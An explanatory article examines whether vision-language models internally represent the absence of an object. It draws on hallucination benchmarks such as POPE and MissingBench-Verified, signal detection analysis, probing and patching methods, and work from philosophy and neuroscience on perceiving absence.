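# Does a multimodal model internally represent that it did not see something?

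## How vision-language models take in an image, and how they name objects that are not there

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and get descriptions of things they cannot see for themselves. Since the first VLMs appeared, users and researchers have found that the models sometimes report objects that are not in the picture. This is usually called object hallucination.

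A user shows a vision-language model (VLM) a photograph of a kitchen with a stove, a sink and some mugs, but no kettle, and asks "Is there a kettle in the image?" The model answers "yes". The mistake is understandable, since kitchens usually have kettles. The model may have had no internal state that reflected the missing kettle, or it may have had one and answered "yes" anyway. An absence signal is an internal state that differs reliably depending on whether the thing asked about is missing. Whether VLMs have one and whether it affects their answers are separate questions. Both depend on how an image gets into the language model.

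### From the photograph to "yes" or "no"

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example because it is small, open and often studied in research on VLM internals. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from an image encoder, a projector and a language model (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It takes the kitchen photo at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. The patches then pass through a stack of layers, in which each patch also picks up information from the others. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives the number of layers as 24. The encoder outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch.

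A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its own word vectors have a different length and meaning. The projector converts them. The first LLaVA used a single matrix for this. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes the step as H = WZ, where Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is the matrix and H is the result. In LLaVA-1.5, the projector is a two-layer network that turns each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096 (*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). The converted vectors are called visual tokens. Each one takes up a position in the input, as a word would, but matches no word in the vocabulary.

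*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training for LLaVA. In the first, the encoder and the language model stay frozen while the projector learns from image-caption pairs to produce vectors from which the language model can reconstruct the caption. In the second, the language model also trains, on instructions and questions about images.

The language model, Vicuna, therefore receives one long sequence made up of some fixed opening text, 576 visual tokens, and the tokens of the question about the kettle. Vicuna has 32 layers, and each one updates a vector at every position, called the hidden state. Attention first mixes in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position on its own. After the last layer, an output layer turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for every word in the vocabulary. If "yes" scores above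 "no", the model answers "yes". In tests on object identification, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that the information about an object is in a subset of the visual tokens and that the model moves some of it to the last position in the middle to late layers. The absence of a kettle has to affect the answer somewhere along that route.

Language models of this type use causal masking, which means that each position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions. Because the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the image positions encode only what the image provides, as *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out. These states are the same whether the user goes on to ask about a kettle, a sink or a giraffe. They may hold something like an inventory of the kitchen with no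 kettle in it, but the judgement that the kettle in the question is missing can form only from the word "kettle" onwards.

The restriction disappears if a developer puts the question before the image. The design of InstructBLIP, a 2023 model that appears in many hallucination tests, also avoids it. *Prompt-Aware Adapter* (2024) describes how InstructBLIP mixes the prompt into the learned queries that collect information from the image, so its visual tokens can differ from question to question.

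Llama-3.2-Vision, Meta's open VLM, takes in the image through extra cross-attention layers, placed after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model, rather than adding visual tokens to the text sequence (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how these layers work in the 11-billion-parameter version. The model compares a query from each text position with a key from every image patch, then gives the text position a blend of the patches' values. *VISion On Request* (2026) notes that when cross-attention is the only link, the visual tokens stay unchanged through every layer. The visual features therefore do not depend on the question either, but the language model also has no image positions for a researcher to inspect, so anything it computes about the missing kettle has to appear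 at the text positions.

### Counting invented objects

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define object hallucination as generating descriptions that contain objects inconsistent with the image or absent from it. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, use the term more widely and also count leaving out essential features. A false yes (affirming an absent object) is a different error from a false no (denying a present one). Both differ from a mirage, in which the model describes an image that nobody supplied.

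The older of the two standard measures is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, devised for captions. It comes in two forms:

CHAIRi = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with an invented object ÷ all sentences

One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photo with no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is invented, so CHAIRi is 0.33, while CHAIRs is 1. The method determines what is in a picture by combining object labels and human captions from MSCOCO, a large public set of everyday photographs. It considers only 80 kinds of object, which do not include kettles.

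The captioning systems of 2018 named an object that was not in the image in 7.4 to 17.7% of their sentences on the main test set. To find the source of these errors, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions the errors resembled. When a caption wrongly put a fork beside a plate of broccoli, "fork" was the word model's top prediction but was not among the image model's predictions. Systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors like this one, which follow the language prior, meaning what the text alone makes likely.

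A single CHAIR score can mislead because the score depends on how the instruction is worded. Li and colleagues gave five VLMs two instructions that mean nearly the same, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second instruction, mPLUG-Owl's average caption grew from 36 to 99 words and its CHAIRs score rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. Longer captions offer more chances to be wrong, and the later parts seem to be riskier, since Zhou and colleagues found invented objects concentrated towards the end of descriptions. The definitions also need checking, because *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) prints the two CHAIR formulas under each other's names, though its discussion of the results fits the 2018 definitions.

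Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It asks "Is there a ... in the image?" and expects "yes" or "no". The usual version takes 500 MSCOCO photos and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come from one of three selections:

- random: any objects that the annotators did not mark in this photo;
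- popular: the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset;
- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects that are in the photo.

The adversarial selection is closest to the example of the kettle in the kitchen, and it is generally the hardest. This fits the same researchers' finding that roughly half of the objects invented in captions were among the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO.

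Yes/no answers might reflect the format of the question more than what the model extracted from the picture, so Li and colleagues compared them with captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned five of them. For these two models at least, the answers and captions agree well.

POPE is widely used, but many of its "yes" labels are wrong or ambiguous. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photos and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. When an absent object is labeled "yes", a model that wrongly says the object is present is marked correct. With the corrected labels, the number of false yeses on the random set almost doubled for most models, and InternVL2.5-26B's rose from 60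 to 111. Many models still scored above 90% on both present and absent objects, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder tests.

Models still often make this error on harder tests. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to pick, for each of 258 photos, a clearly visible object and an absent one that looks like it, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Ten models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, then answered the question "Is the ... in the image?", and five of them answered again with step-by-step reasoning. On average, the models correctly said yes to 97.4% of the present objects and wrongly said yes to 22.2% of the absent ones. These objects were chosen to be easy to confuse, so everyday use should produce fewer errors. Some of the labels may also be wrong. Qwen3.5-Plus, the VLM that picked the objects, later said that about 20% of the absent ones were present, so either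 it is inconsistent or some of its choices were doubtful. The problem also extends well beyond small open models. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), nine deployed models said a removed part was clearly visible in 20.6 to 57.1% of edited photos.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A single accuracy figure can hide what kind of error a model makes. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 85 to 89% for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 38% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions that often come with a misleading statement about the picture. It also criticizes accuracy scores in general for combining wrong "yes" answers with wrong "no" answers. In an extreme case from the original POPE tests, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question, so it scored 100% on present objects, 0% on absent ones and 50% overall, the same as chance.

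Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, separates the two things that accuracy mixes. It assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence that the object is present, and that the answer is "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Evidence varies from question to question, so present objects give one bell curve and absent objects another, lower one. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and the criterion is where the threshold lies relative to their midpoint. With H for the hit rate ("yes" to present objects) and F for the false-yes rate:

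d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a rate into a distance along a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means the model does not tell present from absent at all. A negative c means it leans towards "yes". Since z is infinite at 0 and 1, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) replaces each rate with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1), where x is the number of "yes" answers out of n. With that correction, the model that always answers "yes" gets a d′ of exactly 0.

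Kim and colleagues report that on adversarial POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers correctly for 90.7% of present objects and 68.8% of absent ones, so H is 0.907 and F is 0.312. Then z(H) is 1.32, z(F) is −0.49, and d′ is about 1.8. An unbiased model with that sensitivity would get about 82% right, but LLaVA's bias towards "yes" lowers its accuracy to just under 80%. These numbers also depend on prompts and scoring. Kim and colleagues' rates imply an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 82, while Liu and colleagues, who built the model, reported 84.2.

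| POPE set | Right on present | Right on absent | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.7% | 88.6% | 2.5 | −0.06 |
| Popular | 90.7% | 81.7% | 2.2 | −0.21 |
| Adversarial | 90.7% | 68.8% | 1.8 | −0.42 |

A fixed threshold for answering "yes" explains the whole table. Absent objects that fit the scene produce more evidence of presence, because the scene itself counts as evidence (a kitchen for a kettle, for example), so more of them cross the threshold. The last column does not show the model becoming more inclined to answer "yes" as the questions get harder, since the questions about present objects are the same in all three sets and the hit rate does not change.

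Between models, though, differences in bias can matter more than differences in sensitivity. In Neuhaus and Hein's results with the original adversarial labels, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO affirms 33.7% of absent objects and PaliGemma-3B only 5.2%, a sixfold difference in hallucination as measured by false yeses. Their d′ values are close, at about 2.2 and 2.4, so most of the gap comes from different thresholds for answering "yes". PaliGemma also denies 23% of the objects that are present, against 4% for InternVL. Liu and colleagues attribute the first LLaVA's near-constant "yes" to a lack of yes/no questions in its training data. Newer models can still have large biases. On a different task, telling AI-made portraits from photographs, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 86.9% of the time,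 while Llama 4 Maverick leaned heavily the other way.

So a false yes about the missing kettle, by itself, only weakly suggests that the model failed to tell present from absent. The model's evidence for a kettle may have been low, as it should be, but still above the threshold for answering yes.

### Tools for looking inside

Finding that evidence means measuring something other than the final word. Four tools recur in this work.

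AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the performance of any detector that outputs a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, a d′ of 1.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but incorrect labels can still distort it. *SpecLook* (2026) tested a score meant to rank a VLM's answers by reliability. For the same answers on POPE, the score's AUROC rose from 80.5% to 89.6% when RePOPE's labels replaced the originals. A detector of absence may therefore look mediocre on POPE partly because some of the labels are wrong.

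A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as "the kettle is absent", from a model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the information is recoverable from those states, but the model may not use it. A probe can also succeed by relying on a cue that happens to correlate with the property.

The logit lens needs no such training, because it applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer and lists the words that score highest. It might rank "pot" high and "kettle" low when applied to the patches above the stove, before the model produces an answer.

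Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects a model's answer. A researcher runs the model on a photo with a kettle, copies one internal state, and inserts it at the same place when the model runs on the photo without one. If the model's answer to "Is there a kettle?" switches from "no" to "yes", the copied state carries information the answer depends on.

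## What would count as representing that something was not seen

A probe or a patching experiment may show that a VLM's hidden states differ between an image of a kitchen with a kettle and an image of one without. Several different states could produce that difference, and only some of them represent that the kettle is missing.

### Five states and one missing kettle

When the model answers a question about a kettle that isn't in the photo, it could be in any of these states, or in more than one:

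- No trace of the object. Nothing in the hidden states favors "kettle", and nothing marks the lack of one either.
- A positive code for absence. Some state becomes active because the question asks about a kettle and the photo has none.
- A code that the image is missing or unreadable. The model has received a black square, or no photo at all. This state would be the same for a question about a sink, and it should be inactive when the photo is clear and simply has no kettle in it.
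- Uncertainty about the answer. A shiny shape behind the toaster might be a kettle, so "yes" and "no" get similar scores. The same thing can happen when the shape really is a kettle, so this state follows the difficulty of the question.
- A reportable judgement. The model can state that it did not see a kettle, and the statement depends on what happened inside it when it processed the photo. A stock phrase about not being able to see clearly would not qualify.

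Even a state that is high when the photo has a kettle and low otherwise counts as an absence signal, although a low value is just a lack of evidence for a kettle. A probe trained to output "absent" can score well by reading that low value.

To show a positive code, an experiment needs a third condition, in which the photo has no kettle and nobody asks about one. Kettle evidence should be low whether or not someone asks, but a positive code should appear only when someone does. If the model reads the image before the question, the states at the image positions are the same whether or not the question mentions a kettle, so those positions can't pass this test.

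### Dog or lamp

Suppose the photo shows a dog on a rug and the question is "Is this a dog or a lamp?" Call the model's evidence for each E(dog) and E(lamp). The model can answer by a simple rule:

answer "dog" if E(dog) − E(lamp) > 0

Suppose a model must choose whether an image shows a dog or a lamp, and it picks the object with more evidence, E. If E(dog) is 5 and E(lamp) is 1, it answers "dog", and it would give the same answer if E(lamp) were 0 or 3. This procedure doesn't represent the lamp's absence or require an estimate of how much evidence a real lamp would have produced. Researchers have given vision-language models choices of this kind, and a correct answer shows only that the evidence for the correct object was stronger.

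Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, calls this rule the difference heuristic. It comes from a model of how the brain decides whether a dim light is on. Mazor points out that it works only if the two kinds of evidence are on comparable scales. If a system's evidence for dogs were high in general, it would mistake some lamps for dogs.

"Is there a lamp?" is harder because there is no rival object. The model has to compare E(lamp) = 1 with a threshold, and whether 1 is low depends on what a lamp would have produced in this photo. With a threshold of 0.5, the model that just chose "dog" correctly now wrongly answers "yes". A VLM compares a score for the word "yes" with a score for "no", but its answer alone doesn't show whether the "no" score is a fixed default that the lamp evidence must beat or rises because of a state that represents the missing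 lamp.

### Absence of representation and representation of absence

Each human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but people normally don't notice it. The usual explanation is that the brain fills in the gap. Dennett (1992), in *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, argued that it doesn't have to. Someone who enters a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe looks directly at only a few, and their peripheral vision is too coarse to tell the others from Marilyn-shaped blobs. Dennett proposed that the brain labels the whole wall "more Marilyns" without drawing each one. Similarly, the blind spot falls in a region that already has a label, and no signal contradicts it. Dennett wrote that talk of filling in "mistakes the omission of a representation of absence for the representation of presence". Other researchers have argued from experiments that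 the brain does interpolate across the blind spot, but in either case, failing to represent an absence is different from representing a presence.

The model could wrongly answer yes about the kettle in the same way. It has classed the scene as a kitchen, kitchens usually have kettles, and nothing in the visual tokens contradicts that. For this error to occur, the model only has to lack a state representing that the kettle is missing; it doesn't need to contain anything like an image of a kettle.

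Philosophers disagree about whether people ever literally see an absence. Farennikova, in *Seeing Absences*, says they do. Someone returns to a café table where they left a laptop, and the laptop is gone. On Farennikova's account, visual working memory supplies an image of the laptop, and seeing its absence consists in the mismatch between that image and the view. Martin and Dokic (2013), in *Seeing Absence or Absence of Seeing?*, classify such experiences as metacognitive feelings (feelings about one's own mental processes) that involve surprise, and reject the views that they are literal seeing or merely beliefs.

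A VLM could compute a mismatch between what it predicts from a scene and what the image contains, whether or not it has experiences. This mismatch signal would behave differently from low evidence that an object is present. If a picture of a kitchen contains neither a kettle nor a giraffe, the mismatch signal should be larger for the kettle, which the model would predict from the scene, while the evidence of presence should be lower for the giraffe.

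Mazor objects that a mismatch is not enough to judge that something is absent. If a waiter is standing in front of the table, the view doesn't match the remembered laptop either, but nobody concludes that the laptop has gone. To judge that something is absent, a person has to believe that they would have perceived it if it were there. That requires a self-model, a simplified internal model of one's own perception and attention. Mazor's example is a shopper who can't smell any durian, a very pungent fruit, and sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. Being able to smell the mandarin justifiably makes the shopper more confident that there are no durians, even though the mandarin carries no information about whether the shop stocks them.

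Some of Mazor's evidence comes from visual search. Participants looked for a red dot, either among blue dots, where it would stand out, or among blue dots and red squares, where it would be harder to find. The first trial had no target, and people gave up sooner in the easy search than in the hard one. They had no practice, so they must already have had expectations about how visible the dot would be. These expectations can be wrong. An inverted N stands out immediately among ordinary Ns, but people still search slowly before concluding that there isn't one.

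A VLM might not need a self-model, because training could set a workable threshold for answering "no". Blurring the kitchen photo would help distinguish a self-model from a learned threshold. A fridge would still be obvious in the blurred photo, but a kettle might not be, so a model that accounts for the limits of its own vision should lose more confidence in "no" for the kettle than for the fridge.

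Mazor also doubts that the brain has neurons for the absence of cats, because they would fire almost constantly, as would neurons for the absence of everything else. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* similarly argues that treating absence as the default is efficient, since far more things are absent than present at any moment. Yet *Active encoding of decisions about stimulus absence in primate prefrontal cortex neurons* (Merten and Nieder, 2012) reports neurons in monkeys that respond when the animal decides that a stimulus was absent. *Comparison of abstract decision encoding in the monkey prefrontal cortex* (Merten and Nieder, 2013) compares them with neurons in two areas usually associated with planning movement.

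Two monkeys watched for a faint gray shape, which appeared for a tenth of a second in half the trials. After a delay of 2.7 seconds, a colored square showed them whether to release or hold a lever to report their decision, so they couldn't prepare the movement while deciding. Right after the stimulus, nearly all the neurons that encoded the decision responded mainly to "yes". Late in the delay, 104 of the 708 prefrontal neurons responded more strongly to a "yes" decision and 24 to a "no" decision. The "no" neurons also responded when the monkey missed a shape that was there, and they stayed at baseline when it reported a shape that wasn't.

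These neurons therefore followed the monkey's verdict, whether or not it was correct. A similar state in a VLM would be inactive when the model wrongly answered "yes". So a state that is active whenever the model correctly answers "no" doesn't show that the model registered the missing kettle when it answered "yes". Showing that would require a state that tracks whether the kettle is in the photo even when the model's answer is wrong.

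The recordings are more compatible with Mazor's doubts than they first appear. The monkeys were watching for one kind of thing, and the "no" neurons became active only once there was a decision to remember. A question to a VLM also picks out one object. If it asks about a kettle, the positions after the word "kettle" have only one absence to encode, rather than the endless absences that the image positions would have to encode.

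There may also be more than one code for absence. In *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, Barnett and Fleming (2026) measured the brain's magnetic fields in 29 people and trained a classifier to distinguish reports that a pattern was absent from reports that it was present. The classifier worked from about 200 to 800 milliseconds after the stimulus, but it did not carry over to the number zero. They found a brief overlap with blank displays and traced it to visual features the displays shared. By analogy, a VLM's state for a missing kettle could be very different from its state for a missing photo, and a probe for one might fail on the other.

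### When an internal state is a belief

Even a state that follows the photo might be too narrow, or have too little effect on the model, to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for belief in text models, and a state can meet each one to different degrees.

- Accuracy: what a probe decodes should be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. For the kettle, this means clear photos and objects nobody would dispute.
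- Coherence: "there is a kettle" and "there is no kettle" should get opposite values, and rewordings should get the same one. The decoding should also work for combinations, such as "there is a sink and no kettle".
- Uniformity: the same decoding should work across subjects, so for kettles, giraffes and missing labels on a chart.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it produces its output, so altering the state should change the output in the expected way.

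A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence of representation. Azaria and Mitchell's probes separated true from false statements well, but none of those statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated versions of a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, roughly chance. A kettle probe could fail in the same way if it had learned to recognize photos that don't look like kitchens.

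Coherence alone is also weak evidence, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent across sentences as "this is true". The existing evidence counts slightly against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction separating true from false differed even between positive and negated statements about cities.

Use is the hardest to test, because nobody knows in detail what a model does with its beliefs, if it has any. A system trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs, but its answers would look very different from an honest system's.

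*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises two problems for the coherence requirement. First, models learn from incoherent text, so it is unclear why anyone should expect them to be coherent. Second, a model's probabilities are not probabilities of propositions, so a score of 0.7 for the word "yes" need not mean 70% confidence that there is a kettle. Herrmann and Levinstein answer the first problem better than the second, because they require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful, which is roughly what people have.

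A deeper objection is that belief may not require an internal representation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) similarly infers a model's beliefs from how consistently it answers. On these views, a VLM believes there is a kettle if it says so under every rewording of the question and suggests making tea with it, regardless of what a probe finds. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't need internal representations. They reply that, in practice, language models offer little behavior to interpret and have no stake in a bet, while researchers can read and change their internal states directly.

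Accuracy and use matter most in the kettle example. A state that met both criteria could explain the model's answers, even if it worked only for household objects and no one called it a belief. Uniformity would matter more for building a general detector of hallucinations.

### Four explanations of a false yes

There are at least four possible explanations when the model wrongly says there is a kettle in the photo. The evidence against a kettle may never have been encoded, perhaps because the encoder lost the details of a cluttered counter. The evidence may have been encoded but not used. It may have been distorted during later processing, so that the hidden states themselves supported "kettle". Or the evidence may have been intact, and the model may simply tend to answer "yes".

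A probe can help separate these if it has to distinguish false-yes photos from photos that contain a kettle and also got a "yes". Both groups got the same verdict, so a state that only follows the verdict can't help the probe tell them apart.

| Explanation | Probe | Intervention | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | Fails at every layer | Amplifying internal signals does nothing, but a sharper photo may help | No better than guessing |
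| Encoded but not used | Succeeds | Strengthening the signal corrects the answer, and removing it changes little | Correct only if the report draws on the signal that the answer ignored |
| Distorted | Succeeds before the distortion and fails after it | Blocking the source of the distortion corrects the answer | Affirms the kettle, perhaps with a color and a place |
| Leaning to "yes" | Succeeds about as well as on other questions | Raising the threshold removes false yeses but adds false noes | Often correct if the question doesn't invite a "yes", as in "List what is on the stove" |

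The purest version of the last explanation is an old guessing model that Mazor describes, the high-threshold model. A system detects a present object with probability d, and whenever it detects nothing it answers "yes" with probability g. The hit rate H and the false-yes rate F are then:

H = d + (1 − d)g

F = g

F doesn't depend on which object is absent, so kettles and giraffes should produce equally many false yeses. But on POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives false yeses much more often for absent objects that fit the scene, so a fixed rate of guessing can't be the whole explanation. A bias towards "yes" combined with graded evidence could still fully explain the pattern. Reversing the question gives another test, since a model with a strong enough bias will also answer "yes" to "Is this kitchen free of kettles?"

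Distortion is harder to establish than the table suggests, because even without it, false yeses come from the absent objects that happened to produce the most evidence of presence. Assuming the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rates on adversarial POPE imply that a probe that read the model's evidence perfectly and used an unbiased threshold would still classify about 59% of the false yeses as "present". A probe that agrees with the model's false yeses is therefore weak evidence of distortion. A better comparison would use the same photo with and without the kettle and follow the evidence from layer to layer.

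Interventions can also mislead, because strengthening a signal far beyond its normal range may change the answer through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. The effect therefore has to hold at realistic strengths. Self-report is the weakest of the three tests, because a model asked a second time may process the photo differently and answer correctly even if it had no absence signal when it first said "yes". Even if a probe and an intervention both showed that the model had an absence signal it didn't use, that would not make the "yes" a lie, because the model could have failed to use the signal by mistake.

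More than one explanation may also apply to the same model. It could fail to encode a small kettle-free corner of one photo, and in another photo encode the whole counter well but give more weight to the look of the kitchen.

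## What models answer about absent objects, and how confident they are

Outside researchers can observe only the answers of most commercial models. From answers alone, they can't determine which of the four explanations applies to a particular false "yes", but they can show that one of them doesn't cover every case. If they also have the model's probabilities, they can check whether its output changed at all when the object was absent.

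### A part that should be there

*MissingBench-Verified* uses photographs of objects that couldn't work as shown, such as a kettle without a spout or an aircraft without its vertical stabilizer. The researchers made 452 edited photos from 175 Wikimedia Commons originals, removing one essential part at a time with an AI image editor or a manual eraser. Each original serves as a control. The model sees one photo, writes a short justification, and then classifies the part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. If it finds the spout in the original, an unfamiliar word or an awkward camera angle can't explain why it fails on the edited copy.

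Three people who didn't know which photos had been edited answered "not visible" for 97.6% of the edited ones. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers re-edited any photo that two of the three got wrong. Nine models released in 2026 answered "not visible" for 40 to 70% of the edited photos, though they got 94 to 100% of the originals right. All nine were wrong about the same 73 parts.

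| Model | Originals right | Edited right | Edited, report before question | Edited, report after answer | First errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 84.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 60.6% | 63.7% | 68.6% |
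| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 56.9% | 61.9% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 52.9% | 59.7% | 70.5% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 57.7% | 73.7% |

If both "visible" answers count as "yes", sensitivity (d′) can be separated from bias (the criterion), as with POPE. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a d′ of about 2.4 and a criterion of −0.7, while GPT-6.1 Sol has a d′ of about 2.6 and a criterion of −1.4. GPT-6.1 Sol's values depend heavily on its single error among the 452 originals, so they don't show that it is the more sensitive model. But the 23-point gap between the two models on edited photos may come mostly from different thresholds for answering "visible".

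Prompts can move the threshold too. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, answered "not visible" for 29.4% of the edited photos. Telling it to be a careful visual inspector and to think step by step raised that figure to 45.6%, but also raised the share of parts it wrongly denied in the originals from 2.9% to 7.5%. These rates give a d′ of 1.35 before the change and 1.33 after it, so the new prompt made the model more likely to answer "not visible" but no better at telling edited photos from originals.

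However, a tendency to agree that any part named in the question is visible can't be the main cause of the errors. When the researchers asked five of the models to list every visible part, without naming the part of interest, the models still listed the removed part for 20 to 49% of the edited photos. They also left out 10 to 14% of the parts present in the originals. Corrected for such omissions, their detection rates for removed parts were 40 to 67%, each within eight points of the model's score on the direct question. Learned associations between an object, such as a kettle, and its usual parts would explain this better than a tendency to agree, as would detail lost in the image encoder. Three object detectors that search a photo for a named part also separated edited photos from originals poorly, with an AUROC of 0.64 at best, so some of the difficulty may be visual.

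The last three columns of the table come from a test of whether outside evidence corrects the error. The researchers wrote a fake report of an object detector looking for the part and not finding it. When the report came before the question, the average score on edited photos rose from 50.6% to 57.7%. When it came after the model had answered, the average rose to 66.1%. Even then, 44% to 85% of first errors remained, depending on the model, although the report and the photo agreed.

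Something other than timing may explain why the later report worked better, since that request also quoted the model's first answer and asked it to reconsider. The researchers gave the report only with edited photos, where it was true. A false report about a kettle that was still in the photo would have shown whether the models were checking the photo again or deferring to the detector.

When asked the same questions twice, GLM 5.3 FlashX switched between "visible" and "not visible" on 101 of the 452 edited photos, even though its score changed by only 0.2 points. GPT-6.1 Sol switched on only 25, so most of its errors were the same both times.

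### Hiding or replacing the object

*MissingBench-Verified* queried the nine models through an online service and scored only their written answers. Researchers who run open models themselves can also read the probabilities behind an answer. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models. It first deleted three quarters of the visual tokens at random, which lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. However, the patches had already exchanged information inside the encoder, so the remaining tokens may still have carried traces of the deleted ones.

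They then edited the photos for POPE questions about objects that were present. They blacked out the object's exact pixels, blacked out a rectangle around the object, or used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Object black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
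| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not tested |

Not all of these "yes" answers are mistakes. Blacking out an object's pixels leaves its outline, so a blacked-out baseball glove is still recognizable. A rectangle hides the object, as the waiter hides the table in Mazor's example, so the photo no longer shows whether the object is there. "No" is clearly right only when the object is replaced, and the models still said "yes" in 27 to 63% of those cases.

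The best answer about a hidden object would often be "I can't tell". Lan and colleagues offered "unknown" as an option alongside "yes" and "no", but only for photos that they had degraded as a whole. When three quarters of the photo was black, the models chose "unknown" for 0 to 9% of the questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose it, and answered "no" for 39% of the objects that the full photo contained. Under heavy random noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the questions and Gemma-3-12B for 78%, while the other five models chose it for at most 16%. Gemma's remaining answers on the noisy photos were all "yes", so "unknown" seems to have replaced its "no" answers but left some false "yes" answers.

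Lan and colleagues also report that the models almost never chose "unknown" for an entirely black picture. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a black picture contains no bench or baseball glove, so "no" is a correct answer.

### What the probabilities add

The words "yes" and "no" hide much of the effect of replacing an object. Lan and colleagues measured the model's preference for "yes" at the first word of its answer:

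Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A positive Δ favors "yes". Across questions about objects that were present, Δ averaged 4.56 with the original photo, 2.20 with the object's pixels black, 1.14 with the rectangle black and 1.05 with the object replaced. Replacing the object therefore divided the odds of "yes" by more than 30 and lowered the support for "yes" in 87% of cases, but the average still favored "yes". The published figures don't name the model, so they can't be matched to a row of the table above. They do show an absence signal in the weak sense of less evidence for the object. That signal reached the output but often didn't change the answer.

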